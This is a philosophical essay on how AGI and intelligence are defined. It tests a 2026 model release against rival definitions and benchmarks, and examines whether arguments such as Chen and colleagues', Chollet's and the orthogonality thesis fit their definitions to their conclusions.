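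We would naturally say that the manager can run the factory but doesn't understand it. Her lack of understanding shows up as bad predictions about what would happen if the factory changed. The same is true of someone who has memorised sensible replies in Chinese without knowing the language, and who wouldn't know what to say once the conversation left the script. In this sense, understanding reduces to prediction and planning across a wide enough range of circumstances, including ones that may never come up. A definition that required good prediction and planning only in familiar conditions would be too broad, because the manager would meet it.

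Some people think that understanding also requires a conscious sense of grasping something. If they are right and intelligence requires this kind of understanding, no score for predictions and plans could fully measure intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares leave consciousness out on purpose. They ask readers not to hear "artificial intelligence" as "artificial consciousness", and say they have no problem with people who define "intelligence" differently in other contexts.

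## How much does the verdict on a real system depend on the definition?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can operate ordinary software by itself. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He didn't say which definition he meant, and Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

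A few days later Jensen Huang congratulated OpenAI and wrote that AGI had arrived. Huang runs Nvidia, which made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. He gave no definition either, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes. TechSpot points out that he had already announced AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

Nobody can check a claim that AGI has arrived without knowing what the speaker means by "AGI". But other people have proposed many definitions and tests, and we can check Astra against those.

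### Tests proposed before Astra

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with previously proposed tests. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, says that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The proposals it discusses include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, DeepMind's grid of performance and breadth, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

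Much of the evidence that such a comparison needs doesn't exist. The society had only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers can't explain by how they designed the machine. It is only a reasonable guess that Astra could do what those earlier models did. The society says nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

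The comparison also includes ten tasks chosen by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher. They said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. A forum thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes Marcus as saying at the launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had completed any of them. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

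### One model, two scores

The best evidence about how Astra handles unfamiliar problems comes from ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. It consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, infer what counts as winning and plan how to get there. People can solve all the games. According to Semafor, the best AI models scored below 1 percent when the test came out.

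ARC Prize reports results from two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent with the adapter.

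| Reasoning effort | Standard setup (%) | Reasoning preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | **99.9** |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | **62.7** | 98.6 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. With its reasoning preserved, Astra did almost as well at the lowest setting as at the highest, so it could evidently work out the games. Its weakness in the standard setup seems to be choosing what to write down for later.

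Whether that weakness matters depends partly on what we are judging. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, and the system a customer uses can include preserved reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has each human faculty, so they would be more interested in a memory problem that good engineering can hide. The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect, because a person doesn't forget her train of thought between moves. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same minimal interface.

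Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a complaint that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. The complaint seems mistaken for ARC-AGI-3, because the adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, involves no hints about the games.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Before launching the test, it measured how many actions about 500 members of the public needed to complete the levels. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. So it learned more efficiently than people do, if efficiency is measured by how much experience of the game is needed.

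The verdict changes when efficiency is measured in money. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost almost $19,000, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts. ARC Prize also estimates that a player's brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session. A definition that includes "as efficiently as a human" therefore needs to specify the resource being measured.

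ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, and that it warned at the test's launch that a full score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which a new job or a family quarrel often lacks. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to solve the games in the standard setup, which Astra did not do.

The results count in Astra's favour under a definition based on prediction and planning. In a separate experiment, Astra could write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one to find routes, another to model the guards' patrols, and a third to check its predictions against what happened. Blockhead, the imaginary machine with a stored reply for everything, does not predict or plan for itself.

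### From "yes" to "no" on the same facts

The table gives a verdict on Astra under nine definitions or tests, based on what people had published about it around its launch.

| Standard | Verdict | Evidence and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended ability acquired through language | Yes, and so were much earlier models | Language models do many things that nobody trained them to do |
| Passing for a human in conversation | Probably yes | Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time; **no direct test of Astra** |
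| Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not shown | Near-perfect on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning preserved; **no comparable test of open-ended tasks** |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Probably not | 41 to 73 percent on three tests of computer work; **no human comparison across occupations** |
| Matching a well-educated adult in ten domains | Unknown | GPT-5 scored 57 percent; **no score for Astra** |
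| Beating the median adult in ten mental faculties | Unknown | **No profile of Astra, and no good tests for some faculties** |
| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Not shown | Marcus knew of no AI that had done even one; **no test of Astra** |
| Learning better than people do from far less reading | No | OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips |
| Skill at prediction and planning | High in the games, but no yes or no | **No agreed threshold or range of subjects** |

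Agüera y Arcas holds the view in the first row. According to Musser, he argued in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig that AGI had already arrived, because predicting the next word of any text requires so much knowledge of the world. Bach holds the view about learning from less reading. They give opposite answers, but both could be right about everything Astra can do.

The economic definition comes from OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim that Astra met this definition. Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 percent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on automating multi-step work. A specialist in AI governance at the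 University of Sydney told Information Age that the claims about Astra have serious flaws when judged by OpenAI's own definitions.

These scores alone don't show whether Astra meets the charter's definition, because the charter compares machines with people, and an office worker might score higher or lower than 41.4 percent. The stronger reason for doubt is that much valuable work, such as nursing, plumbing and cooking, requires a body. Brockman could still be right that we are in "the AGI era" in some sense, but it is hard to see how Astra could meet his own company's definition.

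### The case that AGI came earlier

Seven months before Astra's release, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that language models already had general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They start from the informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They require breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each. They use humans as a clear example of sufficient breadth and depth.

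They then separate what intelligence requires from what people merely happen to have. According to Johnson and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the traits they consider inessential include:

- **A body.** The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio.
- **Goals of its own.** The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked, would be intelligent.
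- **Fast learning.** Someone who takes ten years to master chess is as good a player as someone who reaches the same level in one.
- **Freedom from confident mistakes.** People have false memories and cognitive biases too.
- **A human mental architecture.** The human brain is only one way to produce intelligence.

They also argue that a generally intelligent system doesn't have to be perfect, master every subject or surpass humans, since no person meets all these standards.

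The chess example shows how much these judgments depend on the definition. Both players have the same skill, but Chollet would say that the one who learned in a year is more intelligent, if they started with the same knowledge and practised equally hard each year. Anyone who calls fast learning inessential to intelligence is assuming that Chollet's definition is wrong.

Chen and colleagues used three tiers of evidence. The "Turing-test" tier required basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier required gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier required revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They said the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

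### Did they beg the question?

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), the Scholastic philosopher Edward Feser argues that Chen and colleagues assumed what they set out to prove. He compares them to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces that he has found some. Pyrite is yellow too, so the definition can't show that the miner has found gold, even if he has. Likewise, he says, a mere simulation of intelligence could do everything on Chen and colleagues' list.

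Feser also objects that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are just those that need intelligence. He adds that it lists things that follow from intelligence, such as mathematics and science, instead of stating its essence, which he takes to be forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

The circularity is easy to repair, because Chen and colleagues could replace "cognitive" with a list of tasks. The complaint about essence matters less for a working definition, which only has to serve its purpose. The gold example is harder to answer, because someone who doubts that performing tasks is enough for intelligence has no reason to change their mind when a machine performs more of them. But a machine that only simulated finding a proof would still produce a proof, and Feser offers no test for intelligence comparable to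 the tests, such as density, that chemists use to distinguish gold from pyrite.

Feser thinks no such test is necessary, because we know how computers work. Programs respond to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning. However good they become, he says, they can only simulate intelligence, just as a stage magician's methods can only simulate magic. This begs the question in the other direction. Neurons respond to chemicals and voltages, not to meanings, so Feser needs a further argument that brains can grasp meaning and computers can't. The comparison with magicians doesn't supply one, though he makes a longer case in his book *Immortal Souls*.

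Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, relies on a similar idea. He argues that we can explain language models' behaviour without supposing that they are intelligent, because we know they work by optimising the prediction of text. But explaining how an aircraft's wings produce lift doesn't show that it isn't flying. By Vannacci's reasoning, a complete neuroscience would also give us grounds to stop calling people intelligent, unless we exempt humans because the concept was first used for them.

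Daniel Story, commenting on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, noticed that the definition seems to shift. Chen and colleagues first use human tasks as the standard, but they call it an anthropocentric bias when critics say that some of those tasks involve moving a body. Story is right that they can't do both, though they could exclude bodily skills from the beginning, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

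Will Conner suggested that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly, and he thought the example of the oracle did little to answer this. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to Conner's condition because the games come without stated goals. The results don't fully meet it, though, because the designers had already decided what counted as winning and Astra only had to discover it.

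The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a machine like Blockhead would meet the definition. He added that we should consider where behaviour comes from as well as how good it is. He wrote that a shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, but not if she knows that people have been filling the shops with convincing imitations. This is good advice about evidence, and following it means giving machines harder and less familiar tests than we give people, though a machine might still pass them.

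### Famous proofs and easy questions

When the comment appeared, critics could play down what AI had achieved in mathematics. AI had solved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus pointed out in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that some of these had stayed open because few people had worked on them. They also thought the solutions mostly recombined known techniques.

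The results of autumn 2026 are much harder to dismiss in this way, because they settled questions that mathematicians had worked hard on, and nobody could have stored the answers in a table beforehand. In September, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem. Anthropic reported that one of its internal models found the central algorithm for the company's own refutation with no human input. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

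A person who had produced any one of these proofs would count among the greatest mathematicians alive, so AI now seems to have reached the superhuman tier in mathematics, even if a proof isn't a revolution in science.

That doesn't mean Astra has. The AGI Society points out that a model more capable than Astra found the Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra then formalised and checked. If one system excels at mathematics and another at office work, we can't infer that either is general. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* asks what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent. This matters in practice here because "it" could be Astra, Astra with its reasoning preserved, or everything OpenAI has built.

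A system that solves famous problems may still fail at easy ones. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

How much such failures matter depends partly on whether they are predictable. Suppose two models each score 97 percent on an exam of easy questions. One always fails the same 3 percent of the questions. The other has a 3 percent chance of getting any question wrong on each attempt, so its chance of answering a given question correctly five times in a row is about 86 percent (0.97⁵). An employer could learn which questions not to give the first model, but would have to check every answer from the second.

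Unpredictable mistakes therefore matter most under a definition that requires reliability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even very capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors alone don't disprove general intelligence. It also argues that excellent results on one type of test don't prove broad ability. Both points seem right, so it is hard to tell from a single striking success or failure whether a system is generally intelligent.

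### Which disagreements would survive an agreed definition?

If everyone stopped using the word "AGI" and described only what Astra can do, Agüera y Arcas and Bach might have nothing left to argue about. One could say that it handles an open-ended range of tasks, the other that it needed an enormous amount of text and computing power to learn them, and both would be right. The dispute about bodies would also mostly disappear once people agreed whether making coffee is one of the tasks.

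Some of the argument about resources also depends on the definition. Another commenter on Leiter Reports thinks a machine should have to match a person while using the same energy and space, and compares current AI to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved bird flight. Astra may do badly under a definition that counts energy, which is irrelevant if only results count. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* comment posted on the philosopher P. D. Magnus's website, seems right that in cases like these AI has human-level intelligence in one sense and lacks it in another.

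Other disagreements would remain. Quattrociocchi and colleagues define general intelligence as flexible and reliable performance in many environments, much as Legg and Hutter do. Someone could accept that definition and still disagree about whether high test scores carry over to unfamiliar work. Their main evidence predates Astra, and ARC-AGI-3 now counts against the claim that AI can't cope with novelty, at least in small closed worlds. To test that claim in larger, messier worlds, researchers would have to give Astra and a sample of people the same unfamiliar jobs for weeks and compare how often each succeeds.

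Some questions remain open only because nobody has published the test results. Hendrycks and colleagues have said how to calculate a score on their ten domains, so a sceptic and an enthusiast who both accept the Hendrycks definition would only have to give Astra the tests to settle whether it qualifies.

Sharing Feser's definition would not end his dispute with Chen and colleagues. They could reply that a model which proves theorems does form abstract concepts and reason with them, and Feser would answer that it only simulates this. The dispute would then be about what it takes to have a concept, and no score of Astra's would help settle that.

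## When is a definition fitted to its conclusion?

Feser accused Chen and colleagues of choosing a definition that guaranteed their conclusion about AI, and critics of the orthogonality thesis say much the same about Bostrom. The accusation is easy to make because anyone who adopts a working definition does so for some purpose.

A definition is fitted if its terms already contain the disputed conclusion it is used to support. The same definition can therefore be fitted in one argument but not in another. Suppose a hospital counts patients as "recovered" once they go home. This works well for planning how many beds the hospital needs. But if the director uses it to argue that the hospital never discharges patients before they have recovered, the claim is true by definition, even if half the patients are still seriously ill when they leave.

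Drawing conclusions from a definition isn't a fault in itself. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers depends on the definition of "prime", but that definition doesn't mention how many primes there are, so the proof needs further reasoning to reach its conclusion. The director's argument gets from definition to conclusion without any further reasoning. People don't usually ask for evidence for a definition, so a claim about the world can avoid scrutiny if someone builds it into one.

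### Four faults

The most obvious fault is putting the conclusion into the definition. Someone might define intelligence as the ability of a living thing to solve problems, then conclude that no machine will ever be intelligent. This shows only that machines aren't alive, which was not in dispute.

An argument can also go wrong by using a word in two senses. Someone might argue that practising IQ tests makes children more intelligent, and that more intelligent people make better doctors, so children who practise IQ tests will make better doctors. The first claim is true if "intelligent" means scoring well on the tests. The second is about the ability that a score usually indicates in people who haven't practised, so the conclusion doesn't follow even if both claims are true. The mistake is harder to notice in a book, where the two claims may be a hundred pages apart.

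Another fault is changing the definition after each counterexample. A man says that serious readers never listen to audiobooks. His sister mentions a literature professor who listens to them every day, and he answers that the professor can't be a serious reader. If he keeps this up, "serious reader" will come to mean someone who, among other things, doesn't listen to audiobooks.

Changing a definition in response to awkward cases can be legitimate. The zoologists who stopped counting whales as fish, for example, weren't trying to rescue a claim about fish. Someone who revises a definition honestly also admits that the old claim was false under the old definition, whereas the man with the opinion about audiobooks acts as though he had been right all along.

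In "Persuasive Definitions" (*Mind*, 1938), the philosopher C. L. Stevenson described a less obvious fault, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. Many words have a descriptive meaning, which determines what they apply to, and an emotive meaning, the approval or disapproval they carry. A persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning and keeps the emotive one, so people come to approve or disapprove of something new.

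ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* retells Stevenson's example of two people discussing a friend. The first says that the friend lacks culture because he has little education, converses clumsily and makes few literary references. The second replies that the friend has imagination, sensitivity and originality, and is therefore far more cultured than many people. The second speaker hasn't disputed any of the facts, but wants the admiration that people attach to "culture" to go to imagination instead of reading. Speakers who do this often talk about "real" or "true" culture.

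Leslie Allan describes persuasive definitions as attempts to prove the speaker's values true by definition. A speaker who uses a definition to rank imagination above wide reading hasn't given any reasons for that ranking, though there may be good ones. "Intelligence" is an especially tempting word to redefine this way because people admire intelligence so much.

### How to test for fitting

The simplest test is to replace the disputed word with its definition and see whether we still learn anything from the argument. The hospital director's claim becomes "we never send patients home before they have gone home", and the argument about machines becomes "no machine is a living thing that can solve problems".

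Some disputes need more than this because the two sides have different definitions, or none that they can state. The philosopher David Chalmers starts *Verbal Disputes* (2011) with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, but whether he goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the north of the squirrel, then the east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left.

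Roughly, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. To test for this, he proposes a "method of elimination", in which the two sides stop using the word and look for any part of the original dispute that remains. Two astronomers who stop using the word "planet" may find that they agree about everything else concerning Pluto, while two jurors who stop using "murderer" may still disagree about whether the defendant held the knife.

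The method may not work for concepts so basic that a language has no other words for them. If "good" were our only moral word, two people who stopped using it might be unable to state a real moral disagreement. This is unlikely to be a problem for "intelligence", since people can talk about learning, predicting, planning and solving problems instead.

When two people give different answers to a question such as "what is freedom?", Chalmers suggests numbering the answers, as Carnap did with probability. Freedom₁ might be the ability to do what one wants, and freedom₂ the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They can then ask whether they disagree about anything besides the label, such as whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. Numbering also reveals a gap in the argument about doctors. Practice raises intelligence₁, but doctors need intelligence₂, so someone still has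 to show that practice raises intelligence₂.

Another test is whether someone fixed the definition before seeing the evidence. A drug company that decides after a trial what counts as "improvement" can nearly always find some. Marcus and Brundage do well on this test because they published their ten tasks in advance, so anyone can hold them to the list. But timing is a weak test by itself. A definition of intelligence that mentions living things would be just as fitted to its conclusion if it were two thousand years old, and a recent definition may be better because people have learned more.

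Another test is whether an opponent could accept the definition without giving up her side of the argument. Someone who expects machines to become intelligent can't accept a definition that requires life. She could accept the ten-domain test of Hendrycks and colleagues, and so could someone who thinks no machine will ever pass it. An opponent may still reject a fair definition because she sees the evidence going against her, so her refusal alone doesn't show that the definition is unfair. The result also depends on who the opponent is. The definition in the *Nature* comment is fair to people who doubt that machines can do the tasks, but not to Feser, who doubts that doing them is enough for intelligence.

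### Chess after Deep Blue

A common complaint about AI's critics is that they stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard describes a friend who thinks AI already has humanlike intelligence, and that most people in 1995 would have agreed if they could have seen today's systems. People used to treat chess as a stand-in for thinking, but it mattered much less in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redraw the boundary of "real intelligence" in this way to keep humans special.

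If that is their motive, they are making the same mistake as the man with the opinion about audiobooks. In the extreme case, someone defines intelligence as whatever machines can't do yet, which makes "Machines aren't intelligent" true by definition.

But people can also drop a test because they have learned that it was a bad one. Skill at chess is a sign of wider ability in people, but Deep Blue showed that it needn't be in a machine. Someone who had treated chess as evidence of intelligence could accept this discovery about chess without changing her definition, but someone who had defined intelligence as winning at chess would have to call Deep Blue intelligent or admit that her definition was wrong.

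*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses the term "linear model" for the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale. On that model, a machine that beats the world chess champion should rank above nearly everyone. Rejecting the model gives us a principled reason to discount chess as evidence of intelligence, but also to discount silly mistakes as evidence against it. Someone who dismisses every test that machines pass, but treats a single silly answer as proof that machines aren't intelligent, is probably protecting a conclusion they had already reached.

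Béchard's friend may also be too confident about what the reaction of people in 1995 would have shown. A program that could draft a serviceable will would have amazed them, partly because they would have assumed it could do other things a lawyer can, such as remember the client a week later. Their verdict would have depended on that guess about abilities they hadn't seen, and GPT-5 scored zero on tests of that kind of memory.

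People can also loosen a definition to reach the conclusion they want. Someone eager to announce AGI can decide that memory was never essential, then reliability, then learning, as the latest model turns out to lack each one. Any of these decisions might be right, but it would be more convincing if she had made it before seeing the results.

### Can intelligence explode if it depends on its situation?

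In 2017, two years before his paper on measuring intelligence, Chollet published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines until they far surpass people. The essay's opening, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument for such an explosion. Good's and Chollet's arguments both rely on a definition, though they reach opposite conclusions.

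Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first step is true only because of how Good defined the term, since a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, must be far better than any person at designing machines.

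The rest of the argument needs evidence. The definition doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine. It compares the machine with one person at a time, but building it might have taken a team of thousands, and a machine that is a better designer than any one of them may not be better than the whole team. The definition also leaves open how big each improvement would be. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The machines would keep improving forever, but the total gain would never reach 20 points.

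Chollet starts from the claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence, which he bases on the "no free lunch" theorem. He argues that intelligence is specialised for being a particular kind of creature, such as an octopus or a human, and he doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. On this view, intelligence belongs to a whole situation, which includes brain, body, environment and culture. We can't increase it without limit by improving the brain alone, any more than we can increase a factory's output that way by speeding up only the conveyor belt.

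The argument goes wrong by mixing two senses of "intelligence". Intelligence₁ is skill at dealing with one's own situation, including whatever the body and culture contribute. Intelligence₂ is the ability to get results in many different situations, including new ones. Almost by definition, intelligence₁ can't grow without limit while the situation stays the same. But people who worry about an intelligence explosion mean intelligence₂, and a machine with a lot of it might change its situation.

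Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) He objects that the "no free lunch" theorem matters little in a world with patterns, where some methods are plainly more general than others. His example is Laplace's rule of succession, a way of predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives this probability that the next toss will be heads:

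$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, for example, it gives heads a probability of 5/6. The table compares its total logarithmic score over 100 tosses with the scores of two rules that never update, one that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 and one that always gives 0.73. Scores closer to 0 are better.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Always 0.5 | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule |
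|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | −69.3 | **−58.3** | −60.5 |
| 50 | **−69.3** | −81.2 | −71.4 |
| 7 | −69.3 | −124.0 | **−28.1** |

The specialist at 0.73 is only about two points better on its own coin, and it does terribly on the coin that nearly always lands tails. Laplace's rule does well on all three. A person is more general than Laplace's rule, because she would notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails, while the rule would only estimate that heads come up a third of the time. None of these predictors works in every possible world, but it still makes sense to call one more general than another.

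Yudkowsky also tries the argument on a case where we already know the answer, a test that works on many other arguments. People depend on their bodies and environment just as chimpanzees do, yet people got far ahead of them. Chollet can reply that culture was responsible, since he thinks even a clever person raised in the jungle would be little more than a hairless ape. That is a reasonable point about people, but a chimpanzee raised in a city doesn't become an engineer, so the brain must matter too.

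At one point Yudkowsky in effect drops the word "intelligence". He points out that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and tells Chollet to "call it what you like" if he doesn't want to call that an intelligence gap. The question then is whether machines that design machines could quickly gain a similar lead over us.

Chollet has arguments about this that don't depend on his definition. He says that science also builds on its own results, but its progress has been roughly linear. He argues that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, and he adds that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about the recent pace of science, but blames the way people organise it, and he cites the exponential growth of the world economy as evidence that bottlenecks don't always keep growth linear. He also thinks we can learn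 little about machines from human geniuses, because all human brains are so alike. He notes that in three days the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go far better than any human.

These are disagreements about the world, and Chollet could be right about bottlenecks whatever "intelligence" means. So although one part of his essay relies too heavily on his definition, his conclusion doesn't depend entirely on it.

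### A definition worth billions

Chalmers points out that we can't always set a verbal dispute aside. If a contract depends on a word, somebody has to decide what the word means. For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that depended on the meaning of "AGI".

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. The economic definition in OpenAI's charter is too vague to enforce when so much money is at stake. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, The Information reported that the companies had added a requirement that OpenAI's systems be capable of generating the maximum returns owed to early investors, around $100 billion, to count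 as AGI.

This definition passes several of the tests for whether a definition was fitted to its conclusion, though people laughed at it. Both companies accepted it in advance, even though they had opposite interests in the verdict. It also suited one purpose of the contract, which was to make sure that investors could get their money before OpenAI cut Microsoft off. It is somewhat inexact, because lawyers could have argued for years about whether a system that hadn't yet earned $100 billion was capable of doing so.

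The definition would become a problem if someone used it in a different argument. Suppose a commentator says that AGI must be far away because OpenAI is losing money. That might be right in the contract's sense of AGI, but the losses are almost no evidence of what the machines can do, since a company could let people use a brilliant system for free or make a fortune from a mediocre one.

The companies also had to settle who would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could originally decide this, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried it would announce AGI prematurely. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, even after AGI. But OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft once the panel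 verified AGI, and Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods then or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

A panel reduces the conflict of interest, but its members still need a definition, and Scientific American asked how they would decide. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had meanwhile called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, had called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to award itself an AGI milestone.

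The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept a licence through 2032, though no longer an exclusive one. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported that the companies had scrapped it. Someone familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that Microsoft had given up exclusivity in return for certainty.

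When reporters asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring Astra to be AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger. In a report that Siegler quotes, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" instead. While the clause was in force, declaring AGI could have started an expensive fight with Microsoft. Now OpenAI can benefit from the word's prestige without that risk. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. This is close to Stevenson's idea of a persuasive definition, except that a persuasive definition gives the word a new descriptive meaning, and Brockman left users to supply their own.

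### Power in place of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply something like the method of elimination to the whole debate about AI's dangers. They propose asking how much power AI will have, meaning how much it can change its environment, instead of how intelligent it will become. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to keep becoming more capable, but think people can limit those systems' power.

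This passes the main tests for fitting. An opponent can accept the definition of power and still reject the conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, think that a sufficiently capable AI would gain power whether or not anyone intended it to. Both sides can state that disagreement without the word "intelligence", and arguing about it is more useful than arguing about whether Astra is AGI.

But power can't fully replace intelligence. A hurricane changes its environment more than any person can, so we have to add that the changes should serve some goal, which brings us back to steering. Power also depends on what someone owns and what other people allow. A foolish king has more power than a brilliant prisoner, but we would be wrong to conclude from this that the king is more likely to find a way out of a locked cell.

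The same problem arises with a machine on a sealed computer. The machine has almost no power over the outside world, yet people need to know what it could do in a bank or a laboratory before they connect it to one. Narayanan and Kapoor can call this "capability", but anyone measuring capability in general still has to choose which tasks to include and how much each one counts.

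## Is the orthogonality thesis true only because of how it defines intelligence?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which leaves out the choice of final goals. Critics therefore suspect that the thesis is true by definition rather than a discovery about minds.

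### What the thesis claims

Bostrom claims that most combinations of goal and intelligence are possible "in principle", meaning logically possible. He says in a footnote that giving a machine a particular goal may still be hard in practice. The thesis is therefore not a claim about how likely any goal is, although the word "orthogonal" can suggest that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated.

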